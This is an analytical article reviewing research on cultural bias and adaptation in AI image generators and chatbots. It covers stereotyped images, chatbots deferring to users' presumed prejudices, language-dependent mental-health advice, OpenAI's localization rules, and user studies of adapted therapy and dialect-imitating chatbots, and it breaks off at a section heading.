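ChatGPT and Grok followed an explicit instruction, so their results show little about what they associate with Muslims. Gemini's second answer shows more, because the request didn't mention the hijab. Many women in London and Chicago wear one, but Gemini made uncovered hair part of looking Western. This is a single picture, and it doesn't show whether a revised prompt or the image model caused the change.

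The safeguards also contained a cultural assumption. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas removing a hijab only changes a head covering. For a woman who covers her hair out of modesty, the two requests are much more alike than this explanation suggests. ChatGPT later acknowledged that exposing her hair could violate her privacy or religious practice.

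The Guardian ran the test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman without her hijab. It was unclear whether Odoul had used AI. But AI image services can also remove head coverings from portraits people want for themselves. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two of them replaced the hijab with generated hair, so a woman who used one for a CV portrait would no longer have looked visibly Muslim in it.

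### What people notice in pictures of their own culture

Automatic measures can count the sombreros in generated images, but they don't measure whether Mexicans mind them. For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) held five focus groups in late 2023 with 25 people from different parts of India. The participants chose the prompts and discussed the pictures as Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced them.

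Participants objected most to what the researchers call exoticism, which means exaggerating certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. Stable Diffusion 2.1 dressed women in saris even when the prompt asked for Indian people in Western attire, and it made markets too colourful. The model was poor at following prompts in general, which may explain some of the saris, but people found similar faults in a later system.

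Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, had people from eight countries judge 312 pictures generated by Google's Gemini. Each country had about three raters, including a member of the research team. In five of the eight groups, raters said that the clothes came from their culture but were too elaborate or out of date. Mexican raters complained about bright decorations that belong to the Day of the Dead, and suspected that the Pixar film *Coco* had influenced the pictures.

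A second complaint was that images included details from the wrong culture, which Ghosh and colleagues call cultural misappropriation. In their study, an image of an "Indian breakfast" showed dishes from several regions on one plate. Dancers in the poses of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, wore ornaments in the wrong place. Raters from Kazakhstan likewise saw Uzbek and Russian elements in Gemini's pictures of their national dress.

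Outsiders can easily miss such errors, and so can people from the same country. When Gemini put Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen, only the German-speaking Swiss rater objected. The two French-speaking Swiss raters thought the pictures were coherent.

### When the stereotype is poverty

Raters in the study by Kiden and colleagues found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group called every picture of Switzerland stereotyped but none demeaning, because the pictures showed the same idealized country as Swiss tourism advertising. The Ugandan group considered 60 percent of its pictures demeaning. Gemini showed poor, rural surroundings even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One rater remarked that a "house type does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025".

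A chalet and a thatched hut are both rural clichés, but the hut can also stigmatize Ugandans by presenting them as poor and backward. Another Ugandan rater feared that such pictures would put tourists off. Switzerland would have looked worse than Uganda if only stereotypes had been counted.

The percentages depend on very few people, who often disagreed. Nigerian raters considered only 3 percent of their pictures demeaning. But the only woman in the group, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning that two men accepted. In an earlier workshop, one participant thought a picture of children in a Congolese village reflected daily life in rural Africa, while another was reminded of the images that aid organizations distribute.

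Whether a picture of poverty is accurate depends on the prompt. The Indian focus groups weren't greatly troubled when "Indian woman" produced pictures of village women, since most Indians live in rural areas. They objected when "Indian woman from South Bombay" produced much the same pictures, because South Bombay is one of the most expensive districts in the country and a woman from there is less likely to be poor.

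Pictures of poor people can add a further stigma. When Ghosh and colleagues compared "rich", "middle-class" and "poor" Indian families, participants noticed that the poor families frowned and wore dull clothes. One participant thought the poor families also had darker skin, but she wasn't sure. If she was right, the model had linked poverty to skin colour, a prejudice that already harms darker-skinned Indians.

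Prompt revision might make poverty less visible. In the experiment by Urman and colleagues, the word "unpaved" appeared in the descriptions of 6.7 percent of the pictures of India that SDXL made from the original prompts, but in none for the pictures it made from the revised prompts. Marigolds and rickshaws became more distinctive. That may be less demeaning, but it replaces one narrow portrayal of India with another.

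These comparisons varied place and income, not caste, so they don't show how an image system would depict a Dalit family. The caste example from Gemini concerned text, where the model could drop the word "Dalit", but a picture of a Dalit family has to show a house, clothes and skin colour, and any of these could repeat the prejudice.

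## When adapting to a culture repeats its prejudices

A stereotype misrepresents the user, but a system that repeats a prejudice common in the user's culture can also harm other people, including some who share that culture. Suppose a woman in Pune asks a chatbot to write her profile for a matrimonial website, and the draft says she wants a husband of her own caste. If she never mentioned caste, the chatbot has stereotyped her. It has also treated caste as a normal reason to reject someone, which stigmatizes Dalits in particular. The draft still stigmatizes them if the chatbot guessed her preference correctly.

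More accurate information about cultures would help when a system attributes to a culture a view that few of its members hold, but not when most members do hold the view and the system defers to it. Under the usual tests, a system can even score better for deferring. Tao and colleagues, for example, used ten survey questions, one of which was whether homosexuality is justifiable. For a country where most people answer "never", a model gets a better score if it also answers "never".

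### How two chatbots answered homophobic statements

Calls for culturally sensitive chatbots often use harmless examples, such as dinner times and tipping. In *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025) used a harder example, sending eight negative statements about gay people to ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard in February 2024, a few days before Bard became Gemini. The statements included claims that being gay is a sin and that gay people should not have equal rights.

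In some versions, the user gave no other information. In others, the user first mentioned living in Russia or Saudi Arabia, or being an Orthodox Christian or a conservative Muslim. The researchers sent each version to each chatbot ten times and got 800 answers. They sorted the text into categories and counted the words in each.

"Explicit support" covers support for gay people, or LGBTQ+ people in general, stated in the chatbot's own voice or as plain fact. "Rights-based support" covers arguments from human rights, dignity or the harm that discrimination does. "Relativist" covers statements that opinions differ between cultures or religions, combined with calls to respect all of them.

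| What the user mentioned | ChatGPT: explicit support | ChatGPT: relativist | Bard: explicit support | Bard: rights-based support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.2% | 13.5% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| Conservative Muslim | 7.5% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 4.6% |
| Orthodox Christian | 7.8% | 10.8% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.3% | 17.9% | 52.9% | 23.7% |
| Russia | 11.0% | 17.1% | 53.8% | 23.5% |

Mentioning a religion cut the share of explicit support almost in half for both chatbots. Mentioning a country reduced it for ChatGPT but hardly changed it for Bard. Vicsek and her co-authors suggest that people usually discuss religion in terms of values, but discuss countries' treatment of gay people in terms of laws and rights.

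Shares can mislead here because Bard wrote longer answers when it knew something about the user. Multiplying the shares by the length of the answers gives about 71 words of explicit support for gay people per answer when the user mentioned nothing about themselves. The figure fell to 47 for conservative Muslims and 62 for Orthodox Christians, but rose to 98 for users in Saudi Arabia and 121 for users in Russia.

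The chatbots adapted mainly by leaving out support. They also referred less often to respected organizations or large numbers of people who accept homosexuality. Neither chatbot became openly hostile, and text that endorsed anti-gay opinions, or the user's right to hold them, never exceeded 2 percent of the words.

Some of ChatGPT's apparent relativism was probably a stock phrase, because it still responded that it was important to respect diverse opinions when the researchers tried statements in favour of gay rights. But that doesn't explain why the share of relativist responses rose from 13.5 to 24 percent when the user was a conservative Muslim.

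The word "conservative" makes that result harder to interpret, since it describes the user's outlook as well as their religion. The researchers didn't test a liberal Muslim, or a placebo such as the user's favourite planet, for comparison. Less explicit support may also be just as effective. A devout user might take more notice of an answer that acknowledges their faith than of one that flatly contradicts them, and counting words can't show which answer persuades more people.

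Both chatbots are also obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In every conversation the user expressed the prejudice, so the study doesn't show how the chatbots would have answered a gay Muslim who asked for help.

### Adopting one group's values and rejecting another's

Cultural prompting may also make a model more hostile to other outlooks. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. On a scale from 1 to 9, the models rated their agreement with eight statements expressing individualism and nine expressing collectivism, which puts the group's goals before one's own.

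The models rated each statement 100 times without a persona and 100 times with one. In English, German and French, the persona valued individualism. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, it valued collectivism. The researchers then calculated two differences:

In-group bias = agreement with the persona's values, with the persona − without it

Out-group bias = agreement with the opposing values, with the persona − without it

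The personas made the models agree more with their own side's values and less with the other side's. On average, the drop was three times the rise. With the individualist persona, the largest rise for a single statement was 2.45 points and the largest drop was 4.95.

Psychologists normally use "out-group bias" for prejudice against people, but these statements were about values. The persona also told the model to attach "extremely more importance" to one set of values, so rejecting the other set was a reasonable way to follow the instruction. If a model's answers already agreed with most individualist statements, agreement could not increase much.

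The more recent study by Zhong and colleagues measured exaggerated group differences but not hostility, so it doesn't settle the question. A developer who tells a chatbot to reflect "traditional values" should check how the chatbot treats people who don't share them, since it may be less tolerant than the population it imitates.

### Depression in English and in Chinese

Deference can affect health advice even if no one mentions a prejudice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who had no energy and found it hard to concentrate, which suggests mild depression. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely the model would be to recommend a therapist.

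The researchers wrote the scenario in English or Chinese. They also told the model to answer like someone who had grown up in China or the United States. They ran each of the four combinations 100 times per model in July 2025.

| Rating and comparison | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression: English / Chinese | 68.2 / 66.7 (η² = 0.041) | 62.9 / 40.0 (d = 76.90 as published) |
| Depression: United States / China | 66.3 / 68.6 (η² = 0.090) | 63.4 / 62.4, English only (d = 0.433) |
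| Therapist: English / Chinese | 81.2 / 72.3 (η² = 0.348) | 70.0 / 46.1 (η² = 0.701) |
| Therapist: United States / China | No significant difference | 64.6 / 51.5 (η² = 0.411) |

The table gives two measures of effect size. The first is partial eta squared, written here as η²:

η² = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The second, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The published value of 76.90 must be a mistake, since the study's figures give (62.87 − 40) ÷ 2.48, or about 9.2. Even that number means little, because DeepSeek gave a depression rating of exactly 40 every time the scenario was in Chinese.

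All these effect sizes compare a difference with the variation between repeated answers from one model, which is often small, so the differences in points are easier to interpret. Switching from English to Chinese lowered ChatGPT's depression rating by 1.5 points, which would hardly matter to a user. The same switch lowered the likelihood of recommending a therapist by 9 points for ChatGPT and 24 for DeepSeek.

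The cultural instruction had less consistent effects. ChatGPT rated the friend as slightly more depressed when it answered as someone from China, the opposite of what one would expect if it were reproducing a tendency to play down depression. For DeepSeek, language and culture reinforced each other. The published averages imply a likelihood of 73 for an American background in English and 36 for a Chinese background in Chinese. A test that varied only the language or only the country would have missed part of that gap.

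### A norm about getting help or a stigma against it

The researchers asked the models to imitate people, and the lower ratings in Chinese may imitate them well, since bilingual people show a similar difference. But a user who asks for advice needs an assessment of the symptoms, and their severity doesn't depend on the language.

A higher rating isn't always better either. Tiredness and poor concentration can have many causes, so the English answers may have recommended therapy too readily. The study had no clinical judgement to compare the ratings with, so it shows that the advice was inconsistent but not which language produced the better advice.

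A chatbot can respect a norm without passing on a stigma. If a user worries about the family's reputation, it can suggest a confidential service, or a doctor the user could visit without attracting attention. These suggestions take the worry seriously and still offer help, just as therapists who adapt treatment to a patient's culture still treat the patient. If the chatbot instead plays down the symptoms because the user wrote in Chinese, it neither takes the worry seriously nor offers help.

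The harder case is a user who says they don't want to see a therapist. Respecting that wish is different from guessing it from the user's language, because the user has told the chatbot what they want. The chatbot could suggest other kinds of support while still being clear about symptoms that need urgent care.

### Three ways to answer a gay user

Suppose a 24-year-old man tells a chatbot that he is gay and lives in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality. He wants to come out to his mother and asks how to start the conversation.

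The chatbot could follow the majority's norms. It might then tell him to keep quiet for his family's sake, or encourage him to marry a woman. Defenders of this approach could argue that an American company shouldn't tell families elsewhere how to live, and that advice at odds with local values may be useless to someone who has to keep living there.

But the majority's opinion is weak evidence about what this man believes, and what he has already said about himself is much more informative. He belongs to the culture as much as the people who disapprove of him. Vicsek and colleagues also object that cultural relativism, the view that only a culture's own standards can justify moral judgements about its members, tends to portray those members as agreeing with one another. It overlooks how coercion and propaganda shape what people say they believe. In a country that punishes gay people for speaking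 openly, surveys and published texts will probably underrepresent them, and a chatbot that follows the apparent consensus will make their views even less visible.

A chatbot could instead apply the same standard everywhere. It would tell the man that there is nothing wrong with being gay and that he deserves the same rights as anyone else. This avoids stigmatizing him, and he may not hear it from anyone around him. But giving the same practical advice everywhere could put him in danger. Coming out at work or reporting threats to the police may be sensible in Amsterdam but reckless where the police arrest gay men. Earlier research that Vicsek and her co-authors cite found that chatbots gave many queer users affirming answers, but some of the advice could be dangerous in conservative settings.

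The remaining option is to explain local norms and risks without endorsing the norms. The chatbot could describe the law, ask whether he depends on his mother for money or housing, and help him decide whether to wait. It should also allow that she may already know and not mind, since assuming she will reject him would stereotype her.

This approach needs accurate local knowledge, because a wrong statement about the law could have serious consequences. It can also lead to evasive answers. ChatGPT's calls to respect diverse opinions didn't clearly endorse prejudice, but a frightened user might take them to mean that his dignity is a matter of opinion. Explaining the norms works better if the chatbot also makes clear that disapproval doesn't lower his worth. The chatbot then applies the same standard of human worth everywhere and uses local knowledge to explain what people can safely do.

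### The case for a human-rights floor

Vicsek and colleagues favour a limit of this kind, arguing that systems should respect cultural beliefs only as far as doing so doesn't lead to human rights violations. In their view, relativism alone offers no way to challenge practices that harm a minority. They also mention a risk from commercial incentives, since people may enjoy a chatbot more when it agrees with them, and companies benefit from that.

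They want answers to vary by culture, and they recommend that developers work with local LGBTQ+ people, who can draw on the parts of their own culture that support human rights. For the man who wants to talk to his mother, such people might know a religious argument for compassion that would persuade her better than a reference to international law.

Critics may object that the supposedly universal standard is itself Western. This objection has some force, because models' default values already resemble Western ones and a few companies decide how those models behave. The opinion column in Communications of the ACM cites research on the benefits of basing fairness criteria for AI in Africa on local cultural contexts. It also notes that large technology companies have refused to comply with regulatory requests from African countries. Such refusals weaken any claim by these companies to speak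 for universal values.

Vicsek and her co-authors accept that concerns about imperialism are valid and that Western governments have used human rights for political gain. But they cite the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who argues that human rights arose from modern social, economic and political changes rather than from a uniquely Western tradition. They add that Western violations, such as those at Guantanamo, show why human rights standards matter globally. An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is right, and a gay man in Riyadh may want protection from violence as much as a gay man in a Western city does.

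The objection to a common limit is stronger if the limit covers more than rights. The eight statements in the experiment ranged from a religious doctrine, that being gay is a sin, to a demand that gay people be denied equal rights. A chatbot can oppose unequal rights without calling a religion's teaching false, and freedom of religion is also a human right. Same-sex marriage falls between the two because human rights bodies disagree about whether states must allow it. The case for a common limit is therefore strongest for violence, persecution and the denial of basic rights.

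Explaining a norm "without endorsing" it also requires some standard. Presenting disapproval of gay people as one respectable opinion among others already takes a position on their dignity.

### What developers allow

Developers now have to decide such questions in their own rules. In January 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that future versions of ChatGPT would probably reflect users' values and their countries' cultures more closely. According to Vicsek and colleagues, Altman acknowledged that some of the results might make developers uncomfortable, including those about gay people.

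OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, limits such adaptation. It ranks its rules by authority. The lowest rank, "guideline", contains defaults that context can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization must not override any higher-ranked rule, except to comply with the law.

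OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows country-specific versions of ChatGPT to change the language or tone of answers, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why. The company also rules out the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance anywhere. At the time, it was testing a version for students in Estonia that used local curricula and teaching methods.

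A version for the United Arab Emirates could test these limits more severely. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the Emirati technology group G42 on a ChatGPT for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI had described the wider programme, OpenAI for Countries, as "rooted in democratic values" in *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

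The general public in the UAE would still have the global ChatGPT, adjusted where local law prohibits content. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law.

Such a notice is more honest than silently leaving the information out, but it wouldn't help the man who wants to talk to his mother, and it could even frighten him. OpenAI also promises users of its consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. For him, that could include how the police treat gay men and where he could find shelter. If a government counted this information as promotion, OpenAI would have to choose between keeping its promise and obeying the local law.

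The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec refers to norms more directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a default on following relevant social norms and presents it as part of acting with care, which also means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. In the gay man's case, following the relevant norm conflicts with attending to his circumstances if the norm is that nobody talks about homosexuality.

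The earlier limits remain, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the company's highest-level commitments, including the one on localization, had not changed. Under the new guidance, models should also use what they know about a user without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request. A model that followed this guidance would not let a country's majority opinion outweigh what the man had said about himself.

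The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also encouraged but didn't require other companies that build products on its models to follow the limit on localization, although its usage policies still applied. A company could therefore build a chatbot for a conservative market that defers to local opinion more than ChatGPT is allowed to.

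## What studies of users show about benefit and harm

Only studies of users can show whether adaptation helps anyone and how people react when they notice it. Tests of a model's output measure what the model does, such as recommending a therapist less often in Chinese than in English, or moving an Easter egg hunt to Eid. Much of the best evidence about users comes from human services, especially psychotherapy.

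A high rating means that readers found a text suitable, often after only a few minutes with it. Stated preference and trust are a closer guide to what people would choose, but people don't always act on them. Behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion or dropping out of treatment, is better evidence, and health and learning outcomes are better still, because improving them is usually the purpose of adapting.

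| What researchers measured | Evidence about AI | Evidence from human services and products |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of output | Readers rated therapy exercises that AI had adapted | Readers rated the same exercises adapted by a psychologist |
| Preference and trust | Users compared chatbots that did and didn't imitate their dialect or slang | Consumers reacted to products aimed at their identity |
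| Behaviour | Writers accepted or ignored suggestions | Patients completed or abandoned treatment |
| Health | Hardly any | Many trials of adapted therapy |

Developers can do much of the work on a mental health chatbot without evidence about its effects on users' health. *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a therapy chatbot for South Africa based on Ubuntu, a philosophy that emphasizes community. Clinical psychologists reviewed the model, but users had not yet tried it in real time. Research on adapted school problems can stop at a similar stage, as the study by Suchdev and Lovato did.

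### Therapy adapted by people

Therapists adapt treatment by rewriting case examples to reflect local life, translating materials, drawing on religious texts or holding sessions in patients' homes, among other changes. *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* (Arundell, Barnett and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 88 studies of such changes for ethnic minorities, migrants and refugees. It combined the results of 51 randomized trials, after leaving out six with extremely large effects. The difference in symptoms was expressed as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

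If patients score 12 on a depression scale after the adapted treatment and 14 after the alternative, with a standard deviation of 5, g is about −0.4. A negative value means the adapted treatment did better.

The value of g was −0.85 compared with a waiting list or no treatment, and −0.43 compared with another active treatment. If symptoms follow a bell curve, a g of −0.43 means that about 67 percent of people who received the adapted treatment had milder symptoms than the average person in the comparison group. If the treatments worked equally well, this figure would be 50 percent.

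The smaller figure is more relevant to cultural adaptation, because the larger one includes whatever the therapy would have achieved unchanged. But even the smaller figure doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the comparison group might have received a different treatment. Arundell and colleagues note that few trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, compared an adapted version with the original.

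In the review, trials that changed how a service worked, such as where sessions took place or how long they lasted, had an average g of −0.76, compared with −0.39 for trials without such changes. The trials with these changes also compared treatment with a waiting list more often, which makes any treatment look better. But in the trials of CBT for anxiety and depression, the advantage remained after the researchers allowed for this.

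Changes to the content of therapy made no statistically clear difference, but 47 of the 51 trials included them, which left only four for comparison. The review therefore offers little evidence that adapting the text, which is what chatbots adapt most easily, helps on its own. A chatbot might still help by being available at home at any hour, but that benefit wouldn't depend on guessing the user's culture.

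A newer review of culturally adapted CBT is less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 trials with 4,787 participants. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety more than the comparison conditions did, with an effect size (g) of −0.86, but the confidence interval ran from −1.66 to −0.07. For depression, g was −0.59 and the interval included zero. Adjusting for trials that might be missing from the literature reduced the depression effect to −0.34.

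Wakif and colleagues nonetheless list the effect on depression among the strongest and most consistent, which their own figures don't support. Results also varied greatly between trials. For both anxiety and depression, chance would not explain about 96 percent of the variation, so the average doesn't reliably predict what a particular programme would achieve. Only four of the 16 trials used an active comparison, such as muscle relaxation, befriending or standard CBT.

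### Adapted compared with what?

Researchers can measure what adaptation adds only by giving one group the adapted treatment and another the original, but few do so. According to *Neuroscientific Framework of Cognitive–Behavioral Interventions for Mental Health Across Diverse Cultural Populations*, only 13 of 94 studies compared adapted CBT with standard CBT. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, a paper on therapy for Asian American families, reports that only a handful of studies found the adapted version more effective.

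The size of an average effect can hide this gap. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* cites effect sizes from 0.23 to 0.75 in earlier meta-analyses, most of them moderate to large. In one older meta-analysis, *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments*, adapted treatments for depression outperformed the comparison conditions by 0.72 standard deviations. The reviewers excluded a trial whose comparison group received unadapted therapy, because they considered the trial's quality poor.

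The evidence for websites and apps is more relevant to chatbots, but weaker. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* summarizes a review of 55 studies of adapted digital programmes for mental disorders, none of which compared the adapted programme with the original. In a meta-analysis of online and mobile programmes that promote healthy behaviour, Balci, Spanhel and colleagues (2022) combined 13 randomized trials and found that the adapted programmes were no better than the comparison conditions, apart from a long-term benefit for physical activity.

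Research on self-help is more favourable. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders* scored programmes by how thoroughly their developers had adapted them. Across nine sets of results from 684 people, each extra point was associated with a 0.117 increase in effect size. But this compares different programmes, and developers who adapt a programme thoroughly may also test it more carefully or give users more support, so the extra benefit might not come from adaptation.

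Adaptation can also remove something that works. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* warns that untested changes may make a treatment less effective. One possible example is a German sleep course for international students. Its developers translated it into English, cut it from six modules to three and removed sleep restriction, a standard part of CBT for insomnia in which people limit their time in bed. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear whether these changes helped the students or weakened the course.

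### Who stays in treatment

Adaptation could help even if it doesn't make a treatment more powerful, because people may be more likely to finish a programme that suits them. Arundell and colleagues had too little data to analyse dropout. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Tandon, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) examined dropout in 23 trials, mostly of websites, apps and other remote programmes, with 4,656 participants. Dropout ranged from 0 to 66 percent, with a median of 18.7 percent.

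Tandon and colleagues report that deep adaptation, developed with community members, was consistently associated with dropout below 11 percent, while surface changes such as translation alone were associated with dropout of up to 56 percent. The results in their table are less consistent. The 56 percent figure comes from a trial of the German sleep course, whose developers had also changed its content and length and used students as examples. A substance-use programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives was among the most thoroughly adapted, with Native clinicians and community reviewers involved throughout, but 49 percent of its participants dropped out.

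The trials also covered different conditions, from insomnia to alcohol use, and some offered human support. Any of these differences could affect dropout as much as culture does, so the review doesn't establish that deeper adaptation keeps people in treatment.

### An AI and a psychologist adapt the same exercises

Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, tested whether AI can culturally adapt CBT exercises. In June 2025, they had AI translate two Swedish exercises into Arabic and adapt them. One taught exposure, in which people face what they fear, and the other taught people to notice automatic thoughts.

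The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to a psychologist with a Syrian background who lives in Sweden and had adapted similar material before. He took four and a half hours, including two hours of proofreading.

The raters were 128 Arabic speakers, almost all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. About a third were the children of immigrants or refugees. Each read two texts in random order, without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated each text's cultural relevance from 5 to 25 and its acceptability from 1 to 5.

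| Rating and exercise | AI | Psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, first text: exposure | 18.19 | 15.97 |
| Relevance, first text: automatic thoughts | 18.81 | 16.81 |
| Relevance, second text: exposure | 18.78 | 17.41 |
| Relevance, second text: automatic thoughts | 17.59 | 18.44 |
| Acceptability, first text: exposure | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| Acceptability, first text: automatic thoughts | 3.45 | 3.31 |
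| Acceptability, second text: exposure | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| Acceptability, second text: automatic thoughts | 3.38 | 3.37 |

Among the first texts people read, the AI's texts scored about two points higher for cultural relevance, a statistically significant difference. Relevance scores for the second texts did not differ significantly, nor did acceptability scores for either the first or second texts. The first ratings are arguably the better test because raters had nothing to compare the text with, but the difference is too small and inconsistent to show that the AI's texts are better.

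The null results don't prove that the AI and the psychologist did equally well. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The study included only one psychologist, so we can't conclude much from it about how AI compares with psychologists in general.

The experiment didn't include an unadapted translation, so a plain Arabic version might have scored just as well. The raters weren't patients, and nobody measured whether the exercises reduced anxiety. Raters judged whether a text contained the group's shared symbols and regional expressions, so a text full of clichés could score well. Demetry and colleagues recommend cultural sensitivity over cultural specificity, because religion and politics can divide a population that shares a language.

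### The cost of keeping the default culture

Not adapting also has a drawback, because the model's default culture can influence what people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country their whole lives. They asked the participants to write four short pieces in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

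The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o that appeared as they typed. The researchers' instructions to the model didn't mention culture. The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. The first celebrity it suggested to Indian writers never matched the one in their finished essays.

Indian writers still relied on the suggestions more than Americans did. AI supplied about 53 percent of the text in their essays, compared with 42 percent for Americans. The researchers measured how similar the essays were, using numerical representations of their meaning. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it.

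That increase could mean that both groups moved towards the model's usual style. To find the direction of the shift, the researchers compared essays written with AI in one country with essays written without it in the other. AI brought Indian essays closer to unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than it brought American essays closer to unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). Both effects are small. The results are also less certain than they appear, because the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

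The change was larger in a second test. A classifier that predicted a writer's country from the emails was right 82.9 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 60 percent when they wrote with it. Always guessing the country with more writers would have been right about 55 percent of the time. The emails didn't mention favourite foods or festivals, so AI probably changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned.

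The essays on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show how cultural detail can disappear when people write with AI suggestions. One person writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who used the suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, new clothes and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second essay is accurate, but much of it could also describe Christmas.

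The evidence that Indians benefited less is weaker. AI cut writing time by 35 percent for Indians and about 30 percent for Americans, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The abstract's claim that Americans gained more efficiency depends on a measure of writing speed per accepted suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians altered suggestions in slightly more tasks, 63.5 percent compared with 59.4 percent. But they tested this difference by treating 100 resamplings of the same data as new observations, so it could easily be due to chance.

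The experiment shows that suggestions based on a default culture can make people's writing less distinctive, but it didn't test whether adapted suggestions would prevent this. If a system suggested biryani and Diwali to every Indian, it could narrow their writing in another way. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text provided an Indian context, so a system could wait for such context before adapting.

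### Chatbots that imitate a dialect

A chatbot can adapt the style of an answer without changing its substance, for instance by imitating how a group speaks. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not Like Us, Hunty* with 498 Black Americans who used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was.

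Participants saw suggested answers in standard English for one video and in an imitation of their own dialect or slang for the other. They could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so participants didn't converse with a live chatbot. The main analysis included about 400 people in each group, all of whom had noticed the intended difference in style.

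| Measure | African American English | Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | More with standard English (d = 0.12) | No clear difference (d = 0.08) |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (d = 0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (d = 0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (d = 0.21) | Lower with standard English (d = 0.25) |
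| Sense of connection | No clear difference | Higher with slang (d = 0.23) |
| Preference | Standard English (d = 0.44) | No clear difference |

According to the abstract, both groups relied more on AI that used standard English, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for queer slang. For African American English, the effect on behaviour was small, and the stated preference was much clearer. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work had found that people put more trust in warmer, more human-like systems.

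Participants' comments help explain the mixed response. One LGBTQ+ participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Others found the slang excessive or mocking. A Black participant thought the imitation "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of someone who isn't Black programming an AI to talk that way.

Some comments repeated a stigma attached to the dialect. One participant thought the standard English version sounded intelligent and the dialect version sounded like someone who couldn't speak proper English. Participants may therefore prefer standard English because they dislike the imitation, are prejudiced against the dialect or think slang doesn't suit the task, and the scores don't separate these reasons.

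GPT-4's imitations may also have been poor. For queer slang, the researchers asked it to imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. The researchers kept phrases that at least four out of five online raters identified as the intended style, but raters could also recognize the style in a caricature. The participants hadn't asked for the imitation or written to the chatbot in their own dialect, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if a chatbot adopted their style at their request.

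### Products aimed at an identity

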